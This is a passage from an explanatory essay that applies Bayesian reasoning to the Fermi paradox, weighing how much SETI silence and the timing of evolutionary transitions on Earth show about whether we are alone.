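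That result also depends on a prior, over the chances that life or civilization suffers a setback at each stage. Spahn and Teufl let these chances vary uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average chance of a setback is one half. In one of their worked examples, the upper limit on the probability of contact was 0.27 when intelligent species and space-age civilizations each had a 10 per cent chance of falling back to primitive life. When each chance was 1 per cent, the limit was 1, which left room for near-certain contact. Both chances are 1 per cent or lower in only one case in 10,000 under the uniform prior, but in one case in four under a log-uniform prior from 0.0001 to 1.

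## Working out how much the silence proves

A search that finds nothing counts against other civilizations only so far as it would have found them. Let d be the chance that a search would have detected a civilization if it existed. If the search produces no false alarms, Bayes' rule becomes

odds after the search = odds before it × (1 − d).

The difficulty is in estimating d, which depends on both the search and the kind of civilization.

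Weak searches still have some value. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) recall a referee's complaint about an early experiment to detect solar neutrinos, a kind of elusive particle, which was far too insensitive to detect the expected number. The referee compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and his colleagues disagree, because prehistoric people who reached for the moon and failed did learn something about the cosmos.

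### Radio searches

Wright and colleagues measured the coverage of radio searches by defining an eight-dimensional space of possible signals, with three dimensions for position and one each for sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarization. A complete search would detect every transmitter within about 33,000 light-years whose beam is at least as powerful as that of the former planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. It would cover frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz and include signals that repeat only once a year. Together, all the searches on their list had covered 6 × 10<sup>−18</sup> of this space. The same fraction of the Earth's oceans is about 8,000 litres.

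The size of the haystack depends partly on how researchers define it, and Tarter and colleagues defined it differently in 2010. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), their estimate ranged from less than a tenth of a millilitre to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) adds that the search space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that we may not have thought of all of them.

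A single survey adds little to the total searched. In *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) expect about four years of observing with the Allen Telescope Array in California to cover between 5.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> and 3.1 × 10<sup>−20</sup> of the haystack that Wright and colleagues defined. If the haystack were Earth's oceans, that would be another 7 to 41 litres. The survey could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's only within 32 to 79 light-years.

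But the fraction searched is not the same as d. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the haystack gives high frequencies too much weight and doesn't account for how likely each part is to contain a signal. The Allen survey shows why that likelihood matters. Its telescopes point directly away from the Sun, towards places from which the Earth would then appear to cross the Sun's face. Someone there who wanted to contact us might choose that moment to transmit, since both sides can work out when it comes. Those few litres could hold many of the signals meant for us if civilizations do this, but otherwise they are no more likely to contain a signal than any others.

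The evidence is much stronger for one specific kind of transmitter. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports on more than 70,000 stars observed with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. Human technology accounted for all of the roughly 100 million candidate signals. If a fraction f of stars had a detectable transmitter, the chance of finding none around n stars would be (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, which drops to 5 per cent when f is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). Margot concludes, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light-years has such a transmitter.

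That limit applies only to transmitters that always point at us and have beams about 2,300 times as powerful as Arecibo's. If they pointed at us 1 per cent of the time, the limit would weaken to one star in 160. The limit also depends on the search software, which can miss signals whose frequency drifts quickly because of the motion of planets. When Margot added 10,000 artificial signals to the data, his own program found 94 per cent of them. A simulation of another widely used program found 25 per cent of those drifting at 2 hertz per second and 6 per cent of those drifting at about 9.

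Astronomers have also looked at much of the sky for other reasons. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) suggests that ordinary radio surveys have probably covered more of the relevant positions and wavelengths within 200 parsecs (about 650 light-years) than all dedicated searches together. None of them reported a signal from a nearby, old, Sun-like star. But such surveys have not yet covered most of the radio spectrum, so a numerical limit would be premature, according to the paper.

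By contrast, *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) treats the silence as a "complete census" of the Galaxy over the past 100,000 years, because light takes about that long to cross it. In the paper's optimistic case, the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, and each produces one technological civilization during a habitable period of 5 billion years. If civilizations last L years, the number alive at once is L ÷ 5,000, which is no more than one only if L is at most 5,000 years.

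The light reaching us shows each star at only a single moment, so it doesn't cover 100,000 years of each star's history. Radio searches also haven't shown that the number of civilizations is one or less. Even if all million planets had a powerful transmitter now, that would be only one star in 100,000, which is well within Margot's limit. We therefore can't infer anything about L from radio silence in this example.

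### Waste heat and alien machines

A civilization that stops transmitting must still give off heat from the energy it uses. The Ĝ survey looked for this heat in infrared observations of 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Sandberg and colleagues add that only a small subset of the galaxies could have a civilization using more than half. Ćirković thought the result "tremendously" restricted what very advanced civilizations could be like. Wright and colleagues call it a weak limit, because 85 per cent is close to the most that any technology could achieve. They are right about the limit itself, since it doesn't rule out a civilization using a tenth of its galaxy's light.

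Project Hephaistos has looked for Dyson spheres around stars in our own Galaxy. Crawford calls the searches so far initial, and cites work by Lacki suggesting that Dyson spheres may not last long once they fall into disrepair. If so, a lack of Dyson spheres is better evidence about living civilizations than about extinct ones.

There is strong evidence that aliens never took over the Earth for their own purposes. Crawford argues that if they had, life here would not have had its own uninterrupted history. Whether there are alien machines elsewhere in the Solar System is much less certain, because people have hardly looked. Even a civilization that could reach every place quickly might not leave visible traces in all of them. Wright and colleagues note that humans can fly across the Earth in days, yet most places on it show no obvious sign of people or technology.

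Crawford still thinks these searches have a great advantage over radio. A radio telescope detects only signals that arrive while it is observing, whereas the Solar System could preserve objects from any time in the past 4.5 billion years. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be evidence against the existence of civilizations that died out long ago, as well as those alive today.

### The four updates

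Sandberg and colleagues started from a prior that gave a 52 per cent chance that N is below 1, and calculated separately how each of four versions of the Fermi observation would change it. As before, we are alone in the Galaxy if N is below 1, and alone in the observable universe if N is below 10<sup>−10</sup>.

| What the update assumes | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
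| Nothing (the prior) | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever stayed in our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The formula for the sampled stars is simple. If the Galaxy has S stars, the chance that K of them, picked at random, have no civilization is

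(1 − N ÷ S)<sup>K</sup>.

If the Galaxy has 100 billion stars and a million civilizations, the chance that a sample of 1,000 stars contains none of them is 99 per cent. With 100 million civilizations, it falls to 37 per cent. The sample is therefore evidence only against an extremely crowded Galaxy, which already had a low prior probability.

For the second update, let v be the volume within 18 parsecs (59 light-years) of us and V the volume of the Galaxy. If civilizations lie at random, the chance that none is within range is

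e<sup>−Nv÷V</sup>.

The paper prints one minus this expression, which is the chance that at least one civilization is within range. If that were the chance of silence, silence would be impossible in an empty Galaxy, so the printed formula must be a slip.

The distance is a more serious problem. Sandberg and colleagues chose 18 parsecs (about 59 light-years) because one estimate says humanity's ordinary radiation could be detected from that far away. Spahn and Teufl think a signal like our radio leakage would be detectable only from less than 10 light-years away. At the density of stars they use, a sphere of that radius contains about 17 stars, too few to change the 52 per cent noticeably.

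The third update uses the Ĝ survey. Sandberg and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance that a civilization can take over the energy of a whole galaxy at all. If it can, they gave each civilization a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. Their formula for the chance of seeing no such civilization in K galaxies is

1 − P × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>K</sup>),

where P is the 50 per cent and s the 1 per cent. This can't be what they used, because it doesn't contain N and so can't favour one value of N over another. If the exponent is K × N, the number of civilizations in all the surveyed galaxies, a rough recalculation with their prior gives about 67 per cent, close to the reported 66.

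The formula for settlement starts from the rate at which civilizations arise, N ÷ L. If the Galaxy has been habitable for A years and settlers take T years to cross it, the chance that no civilization arose early enough to reach us is

e<sup>−(N÷L)(A−T)</sup>.

The paper adds a second term, which is one minus this expression, multiplied by α ÷ (α + 1), where α is between 2 and 3 and depends on the shape of the Galaxy. The term seems intended for civilizations that are still spreading and may not have reached us, but the formula also applies it to those that have had plenty of time to do so. The chance of silence therefore cannot fall below two thirds, however many civilizations there are, and the 52 per cent could rise to no more than 62.

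A result of 99.6 per cent requires the silence to be about 230 times as probable when N is below 1 as when it is higher. If the second term is removed and settlers have 10 billion years to arrive, the same prior gives more than 99.9 per cent. The reported figure is therefore reasonable for a model in which settlers who could have come would have come, even though the printed formula doesn't produce it.

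The large gap between the third and fourth results, 66 and 99.6 per cent, comes mostly from assuming a 50 per cent chance that galaxy-wide civilizations are impossible. It does not show that finding none in 100,000 galaxies is weaker evidence than an unsettled Earth. Under that assumption, the chance of silence is always at least a half, and the survey result could not have exceeded 68 per cent. If such civilizations were certainly possible, with everything else the same, the survey would make it practically certain that N is below 1. The settlement update does not similarly allow for the possibility that lasting settlement never happens.

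### Missing every civilization at once

In discussing this weakness, Sandberg and colleagues distinguish individual failures, in which we happen to miss one civilization, from systematic failures, in which something prevents us from recognizing any of them. A systematic failure could hide a large number of civilizations, but individual failures are unlikely to, just as separate nuclear wars are unlikely to destroy them all.

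If the chance of a systematic failure is z, the likelihood of silence becomes

z + (1 − z) × (its likelihood without such a failure).

The next table applies this to the 99.6 per cent, treating silence as certain when N is below 1.

| Chance of a systematic failure | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 55% |

Silence is not quite certain when N is below 1, because many short-lived civilizations could have existed and died out, and any of them might have sent settlers. Allowing for that lowers the figures for 10 and 50 per cent by only a point or two.

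Sandberg and colleagues correctly describe the answer as a linear interpolation between the prior and the result without failures. The weight on the prior should be the chance of a systematic failure given the silence. Because such a failure guarantees silence, observing silence raises that chance from z, here 10 per cent, to about 18 per cent. Using this updated weight gives an answer of 91 per cent, whereas using z would give 95.

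They conclude that their qualitative results hold unless someone is very confident that z is large. This is true of the claim that we may well be alone, which holds in every row of the table. But the claim that we are almost certainly alone holds only if z is about 1 per cent or less.

That is hard to defend for settlement. In the model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the Earth could lie in a gap in a settled Galaxy. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020) calls the results of such models "a mixed bag for SETI optimists", and the results do not show how probable the gaps are. No one knows whether interstellar settlement is practical, and we would also see no one if other civilisations were successfully hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes. With these possibilities open, 10 per cent seems a modest allowance and 50 per cent is not absurd.

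Astronomers could also be looking at alien technology without recognizing it. Crawford quotes Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers treat every source as natural unless it is clearly artificial. As their theories improve, they can explain more signals as natural, which makes it harder to prove that any signal is intentional. Crawford takes the possibility seriously but doubts that it explains the whole silence. He argues that some alien activities would be obvious and that some civilizations might want us to notice them. The second argument works only if there are enough civilizations for at least one to want attention.

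### Whether a signal would have arrived

Spahn and Teufl's simulation concerns the earlier question of whether there was any signal for us to miss. They treat each planet's path from no life to a space age as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next change depends only on the present state. A planet stays in each of four stages for a random time, then advances or falls back.

Signals count only if they come from within 500 light-years, a range that contains about 2.1 million stars at the assumed density. In the main example, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet. Life takes an average of 500 million years to begin, intelligence another 4 billion and a space age another million, and the space age then lasts 1,000 years. Each stage after the first carries a 10 per cent chance of falling back to a much earlier one, and the risk is higher for life around red dwarfs. On these assumptions,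 the chance that a signal has reached us is 5.5 per cent from within 300 light-years and 23 per cent from within 500.

Spahn and Teufl then drew 100,000 random combinations of settings for each assumed share of stars with habitable planets. They calculated an upper limit on the chance of contact for each combination.

| Stars with a habitable planet | Median limit, all settings | Median limit, Earth-like timelines |
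|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.054 |
| 10 to 60% together | 0.21 | 0.034 |

These figures are estimates of d, not of the chance that we are alone, and they assume that we would notice every signal that arrived. Suppose someone thinks our neighbourhood is equally likely to be empty or to be inhabited with a contact probability of 0.42. After hearing nothing, that person should still put the chance that it is inhabited at 37 per cent. If the contact probability were 0.054, the chance would be about 49 per cent.

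A low chance of contact is also compatible with a well-populated Galaxy. If the rest of the Galaxy resembled the neighbourhood in the main example, it would contain more than 10,000 civilizations at any one time, but our chance of having received a signal would still be less than one in four. Sandberg and colleagues would count that Galaxy as far from empty. Their 52 per cent figure concerns how many civilizations exist, so it neither supports nor contradicts Spahn and Teufl's result.

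Spahn and Teufl call the ranges of their settings "certainly arbitrary", and their result depends heavily on the limit of 500 light-years. If stars were spread just as densely farther out, doubling the limit would include eight times as many and raise the 23 per cent in the main example to almost 90. The cap of 10,000 years on the average space age also excludes the long-lived civilizations that would be easiest to find.

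In other ways the model makes contact too easy. It assumes that every civilization transmits in all directions throughout its space age, and that we have been able to hear the whole sky almost continuously since the 1960s. Margot's search could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's out to 415 light-years, but only from stars in the telescope's narrow beam during short scans. Actual searches would miss many signals that the model counts as contacts, so the real d for radio is probably lower than these ranges suggest.

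### Whether visitors are already here

Some people reject the starting point of all these calculations because they think aliens are already visiting us. They cite unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the newer name for UFOs, as evidence. The Fermi observation is that we have no accepted evidence of aliens. This would still be true if some UAP were alien craft, but only because we had failed to recognize them, and every update towards an empty Galaxy would be a mistake.

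The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the prior probability of alien visits is not low enough to justify dismissing the reports unexamined. Good evidence can overcome a low prior. If the prior were one in 1,000, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as probable with visitors as without them to produce even odds. A large number of unexplained sightings doesn't come close to that by itself, because balloons, aircraft, faulty sensors and honest mistakes would leave some sightings unexplained even if there were no visitors.

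Crawford gives three reasons for doubting that UAP solve the Fermi paradox. Nothing logically connects an unexplained phenomenon with extraterrestrials, and enthusiasts assume the connection. There is also no persuasive evidence that UAP are caused by aliens. Finally, if aliens are here today, the Galaxy must be full of technological species, and nothing else suggests that it is.

Crawford's first two reasons concern the likelihoods, and they are convincing. Anyone who offers UAP as evidence for aliens has to say what we would observe from alien craft but not from other causes. His third reason is weaker. The lack of other evidence for aliens counts for little, because the radio searches so far could easily have missed a well-populated Galaxy. Visits also would not require many species, since a single old one could have spread widely or sent long-lasting probes. Crawford still wants scientists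 to study UAP, in case they turn out to be something new.

The possibility of visitors also limits how confident anyone can be that we are alone. We can't be alone in the Galaxy and also have visitors from it, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Anyone who accepts the 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone must therefore put the chance that any UAP is the work of another civilization in the Galaxy at less than 0.4 per cent, or one in 250.

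## Using Earth's history as evidence

The existence of life on Earth is not good evidence that life is common, because nobody could have grown up on a lifeless planet. Observers will find life on their own planet whether life begins on every suitable planet or on one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where conditions produced them.

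The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared treating life on Earth as evidence that life is common to a mistake a farmer might make with a trap. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the farmer wants to know whether mice or rats are taking it. The first animal caught is a mouse, but if the trap is too small for a rat, it would probably have caught a mouse first whichever animal was to blame. Similarly, the existence of life on Earth has a probability of 1 whether life is common or rare, so on Carter's view it does not change the odds. (Under the self-indication assumption, which the next section covers, this step does not hold.) A second inhabited planet would be evidence that life is common, because we were not bound to find one.

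The dates in Earth's history might still be informative. Life must have begun here for us to exist, but it could have begun early or late, and humans could have appeared soon afterwards or just before the planet became uninhabitable.

### Carter's coincidence

Evolution took roughly 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Carter thought it strange that these times are so close. The time evolution takes depends on the complexity of living things, and the Sun's lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity, so either could have been thousands of times longer than the other.

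Carter considered how long evolution would typically need to produce observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever. If it needed much less time than the Sun provides, we should have appeared much earlier. If it needed about the same time, the match would be a coincidence, which he considered implausible in advance. If it needed far more time, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so while their stars could still support life. Observers on those few planets would be unlikely to appear early, so they would usually find that much of the available time had passed. Carter chose the last possibility and concluded that civilizations like ours are extremely rare.

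The argument assumes that nothing delayed evolution, and Carter said he could think of no reason for a long delay. He did think evolution had been slow, and estimated that natural selection could have produced humans tens of thousands of times faster if it had consistently favoured changes in that direction. But selection favours whatever is useful at the moment, so he treated the important advances as chance events. Some, such as eyes, would evolve quickly on almost any planet with life, and only the very slow ones affect the argument.

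### Random points in a window

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time far exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose that observers require n hard steps in a fixed order, and that the planet is habitable for a time T. Once step i becomes possible, it happens at a constant rate λ<sub>i</sub>, so the probability density for a wait of length t is

λ<sub>i</sub> × e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub>t</sup>.

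For a hard step, λ<sub>i</sub>t is tiny throughout the window, so the exponential is almost 1 and the density is almost constant. Multiplying the densities for all n steps gives λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>n</sub>, which does not depend on when the steps happen. Therefore, on planets where every step succeeds in time, all possible sets of dates are equally probable. Choosing n points at random in the window and sorting them gives the same distribution.

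The points divide the window into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each has the same average length, T ÷ (n + 1). The last gap is the time between the final step and the end of habitability.

The chance that a planet completes all the steps is

λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>n</sub> × T<sup>n</sup> ÷ n!

If there are five steps and each typically takes 100 times as long as the window, the chance of completing all five within the window is about 8 in 10<sup>13</sup>. Making every step ten times harder would reduce that chance by a factor of 100,000, but the dates of the steps on the successful planets would look the same. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step was from its date.

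Carter used the Sun's whole lifetime as his window. About half of it is left, so the formula gives n = 1. He allowed for one or two steps and suggested the origin of the genetic code and the last stage in the brain's development as candidates. Later climate models shortened the window, because the Sun is gradually brightening and will make the Earth unfit for complex life in roughly a billion years. If T is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, 5.5 ÷ (n + 1) = 1, so n is between 4 and 5. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists similar results. Andrew Watson found that four steps fitted best, Carter later preferred five or six, and David Waltham could not exclude as many as twelve.

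One gap is weak evidence about n, the number of hard steps. The probability density for having a time g left is (n ÷ T) × (1 − g ÷ T)<sup>n−1</sup>. With 1 billion years left out of 5.5, the density is highest for five steps, but it is 45 per cent as high for one step and 59 per cent as high for twelve. The formula also assumes at least one hard step, so a good fit cannot prove that there was one.

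### What an early start to life shows

Suppose the origin of life was the first of five hard steps. The chance that it happened in the first 300 million years of a 5.5-billion-year window is

1 − (1 − 0.3 ÷ 5.5)<sup>5</sup>,

or about 24 per cent. This holds even if life begins on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Nearly a quarter of the observers in such a universe would find that life had begun early on their planet, and they could easily conclude that it must begin easily everywhere. If life really did begin easily, almost all observers would find an early start. An early start therefore favours easy life by about 4 to 1 in this example, which is some evidence but not much.

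Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out the strength of this evidence for a model in which life begins at an unknown constant rate λ. Let a be the longest that life could have taken to appear on Earth, and b the longest it could have taken and still left time for humans to evolve. The likelihood of the early start is

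(1 − e<sup>−λa</sup>) ÷ (1 − e<sup>−λb</sup>).

Suppose life began on Earth within a years of the planet becoming habitable, and had to begin within b years for observers to have evolved by now. Given that we exist, the probability of such an early start is close to 1 if life arises at a very high rate. At lower rates the probability falls towards a ÷ b, but never below it. The early start can therefore never favour rapid life by more than b ÷ a. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, a is 200 million years and b is 3 billion, so the limit is 15 to 1. In a conservative case, where a is 800 million years and b is 900 million, it is only 1.1 to 1.

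They then tried three priors in the optimistic case, all allowing rates up to 1,000 per billion years. A prior uniform in the rate made it almost certain that life arises rapidly, and a prior uniform in the average waiting time made it almost certain that life arises slowly. The data hardly changed either result. The data did change the result for a log-uniform prior with a minimum rate of 0.001 per billion years, leaving a 12 per cent chance that the rate was below 1 per billion years. Extending the range down to 10<sup>−22</sup>, roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, raises that chance to nearly 40 per cent by their formula. The result therefore depends on an unknown lower limit, as it did for the priors on abiogenesis discussed earlier.

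Spiegel and Turner simply assumed how long intelligence needs to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that time as unknown too, with one rate for the start of life and another for the rise of intelligence. He dated the start of habitability to 4.404 billion years ago, when there was already liquid water, and its end to 0.9 billion years from now. This makes T 5.304 billion years. To avoid choosing a prior for the rates, he compared the extremes, in which life typically begins much faster or much more slowly than it did on Earth. If life appeared within a time a, the odds in favour of rapid life are at least

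T ÷ 2a,

as long as a is below about 900 million years. A slightly different formula applies above that.

The evidence for very early life has since become stronger. In 2024, Moody and colleagues used genetic differences and fossils to date the last universal common ancestor, from which all known life descends, to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping used this date in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) and got odds of 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence.

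| Analysis and evidence | Life appeared within | Odds for rapid life |
|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and Turner, conservative case | 800 million years | 1.1 to 1 |
| Spiegel and Turner, optimistic case | 200 million years | 15 to 1 |
| Kipping, microfossils | 939 million years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Kipping, disputed carbon traces | 304 million years | 8.7 to 1 |
| Kipping, common ancestor | 204 million years | 13 to 1 |

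Kipping found that the odds stayed at 10 to 1 or above however long the biosphere ultimately lasts, even if an unknown civilization had arisen on Earth 535 million years ago. But the uncertainty in the ancestor's date alone puts the odds anywhere from about 10 to 1 to about 18 to 1, and Kipping warns that the date may not stand up to scrutiny.

The bigger weakness is that his model has only one step between life and intelligence. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, the planets where intelligence arose would more often have needed life to start early, and a similar calculation gives odds between 5 to 1 and 6 to 1. The odds of 13 to 1 are therefore a minimum only if intelligence arises in a single step.

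Neither figure is the probability that life emerges rapidly, which also depends on how likely this seemed beforehand. Evidence of 13 to 1 would raise an initial probability of 50 per cent to 93 per cent, but would raise one of 0.1 per cent to only 1.3 per cent.

### What "rapid" means for other planets

Kipping's result favours the view that if the early Earth could start again, life would reappear within a few hundred million years. The same should be true of any planet that shares whatever conditions let life start early here.

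No one knows what those conditions were. Many planets may qualify if life needs only liquid water, rock and a source of energy, but very few may if it also needs an unusual mixture of minerals, or the aftermath of a collision like the one that formed the Moon. Even if only one planet in a trillion met the requirements, life could begin quickly on every planet that did, and the dates on Earth would be the same. Kipping makes this point in both papers. Astronomers often call a planet Earth-like because of its size and distance from its star, which is a much looser standard than meeting the requirements for life.

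The Earth may also be unusually favourable to the origin of life. Spiegel and Turner point out that if the rate at which life begins varies between planets, observers will tend to live where that rate is high. The Earth's rate would then be higher than the average for planets that look similar from a distance.

Under Sandberg and colleagues' prior for the Drake equation, odds of 13 to 1 in favour of life arising easily would reduce the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52 per cent to about 16 per cent. This calculation applies evidence about Earth-like conditions to every planet in a much broader class, so the real reduction should be smaller, though nobody can say by how much.

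Even if life starts quickly, it may not lead to civilizations. Kipping's 2020 analysis compared the case in which intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than it did on Earth with the average over all possible rates. Earth's dates favoured the slow case by about 3 to 2, which is very weak evidence. But they were strong evidence against intelligence usually evolving very quickly, since it took about 4 billion years here. That conclusion assumes that intelligence could have evolved at any point in that time.

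### The timing of later transitions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended the analysis to four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. In their main example, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. Life appeared by 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion, and intelligence about now.

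They inferred the rates of the transitions from these dates, without assuming that the steps were hard. They gave each transition's typical waiting time a log-uniform prior, ranging from 10<sup>−14</sup> billion years, about the time bacteria take to divide, to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They then calculated the likelihood of the dates, given that every transition had to happen before the window closed. The table lists several chances that a planet like the Earth completes all the transitions, with the probability that the rates are high enough to give each chance.

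| Transitions | Chance above 1%, before dates | Chance above 1%, after dates | Chance above 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>, after dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

With all four transitions, there is also an 89 per cent probability that the chance is below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it needs similar transitions elsewhere, and that we may be alone in the observable universe.

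The dates are evidence against short typical waits, but they barely distinguish between very long ones. A transition that took a billion years is very unlikely to have a typical wait of a hundred million, but a typical wait of a trillion years fits about as well as one of a trillion trillion. The extreme figures in the table therefore depend on how much prior probability goes to enormous waits. In the model with three transitions, the prior would have to limit typical waits to about 6 billion years for there to be an even chance that a planet's chance exceeds 10 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call limits like this unrealistically small. Nobody knows enough about the origin of life or of eukaryotes to justify such a limit, but there are also no measurements showing a wait of 10<sup>10</sup> billion years.

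The dates still make a large difference. For three transitions, they reduce the odds that the chance is above 1 per cent by a factor of about 170. This is because nearly all the cases in the prior with a chance that high include at least one transition that typically takes under a million years, while the real transitions took hundreds of millions. Those cases would become plausible again if something had delayed the transitions.

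Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested one such delay. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates, 340 million years ago. They still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that the rates give a planet less than one chance in 10<sup>12</sup>. But they still attributed the remaining waits of 460 and 340 million years to chance, so the test does not address the possibility that changes in the environment account for most of those waits too.

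### Steps that waited for the planet

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans arrived late because the Earth was unfit for them until recently. Carter could not think of a delay of this kind. Their main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has therefore been reliably suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of Earth's history.

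They considered the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of eukaryotes, of animals, and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why an event might look unique:

- Other lineages made the same transition and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants. Only three such species are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.
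- The first lineage to succeed took the available resources, and later ones could not compete.
- The first success changed the planet. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and its descendants then filled the air with oxygen.

These possibilities weaken the inference that a step that happened only once was improbable, but they do not show that any of the five steps was easy. Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

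They also concede that the spacing of the five events seems to support the hard-steps model. The gaps average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three. But hard steps behave like random points, which tend to cluster. With five of them in 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation of the gaps should be nearly 0.8 billion years, but the observed figure is between 0.2 and 0.4. The candidates are therefore more evenly spaced than we would expect under the model. This is poor evidence against the model, though, because people chose the candidates from a longer list, and some of those people had even spacing in mind.

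A harder problem for Mills and colleagues is that Carter's argument also applies to oxygen. If the air on a planet like ours typically takes much longer than 5 billion years to become breathable, then oxygenation is a hard step. If it typically takes about as long as it did here, the similarity between that time and the Sun's lifetime is again a coincidence. Mills and colleagues accept that unlikely changes in the environment would be "geologic" hard steps, but think that rising oxygen was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had begun. Some models support this. In others, the rise depends on the slow cooling of the Earth's interior, which would give a physical reason for a delay of billions of years and make the coincidence less surprising. Oxygen may also usually rise faster on other planets than it did on Earth.

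Oxygen does not explain the whole delay either. Humans appeared about 400 million years after it reached nearly its present level, in a window that should last about 1.4 billion years. That timing is compatible with a typical wait of a few hundred million years, which would make intelligence likely on a planet that reached the same stage, but also with a typical wait of many billions of years.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) traces the case for improbable steps to Carter and presents Mills and colleagues' environmental windows as the alternative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already written in 2021 that any rival model must explain why several transitions took so long, not just the last. Mills and colleagues offer such an explanation for eukaryotes, animals and humans, all of which need oxygen. Their explanations for the first two steps are more tentative. For example,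 photosynthesis that releases oxygen may not have been possible until the oceans cooled, but climate models suggest that the oceans may never have been too hot.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of Earth-like planets could provide the most direct test. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many planets should resemble the early Earth, with life but no oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, planets at every main stage of Earth's history should be common, with more oxygen on the older ones, and signs of technology should be common on those that are old enough.

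Even a small survey would help. If 30 suitable planets of the right age all lacked oxygen, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the share of such planets that have it. That would weaken the view that oxygen inevitably appears given enough time, but it would not show whether the share is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Finding oxygen produced by life on several of the planets would show that the early steps are not hard, but not whether it is hard for animals or intelligence to evolve.

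A second, independent origin of life, on Mars or on Earth, would be stronger evidence than any earlier date for the first. Our existence did not require a second origin, so the selection effect would not explain it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a second origin would rule out extremely long waits for life to begin. To do the same with dates alone, geologists would have to show that life began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable. Life on Mars would count as a second origin only if it did not share an ancestor with ours, since rocks can carry microbes between the two planets.

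Fossils could provide the same kind of evidence for later steps. Some fossils that look like early eukaryotes might come from separate mergers between bacteria and archaea, another group of simple cells. If palaeontologists could show this, the origin of eukaryotes would no longer look unique. Better records of ancient oxygen would show whether each transition followed soon after conditions allowed it, as Mills and colleagues expect, or hundreds of millions of years later.

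Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that explanations of the origins of life and of eukaryotes will have to include very rare accidents. They accept that discovering an easy route to either, such as a chemical route from simple molecules to life, would falsify this prediction.

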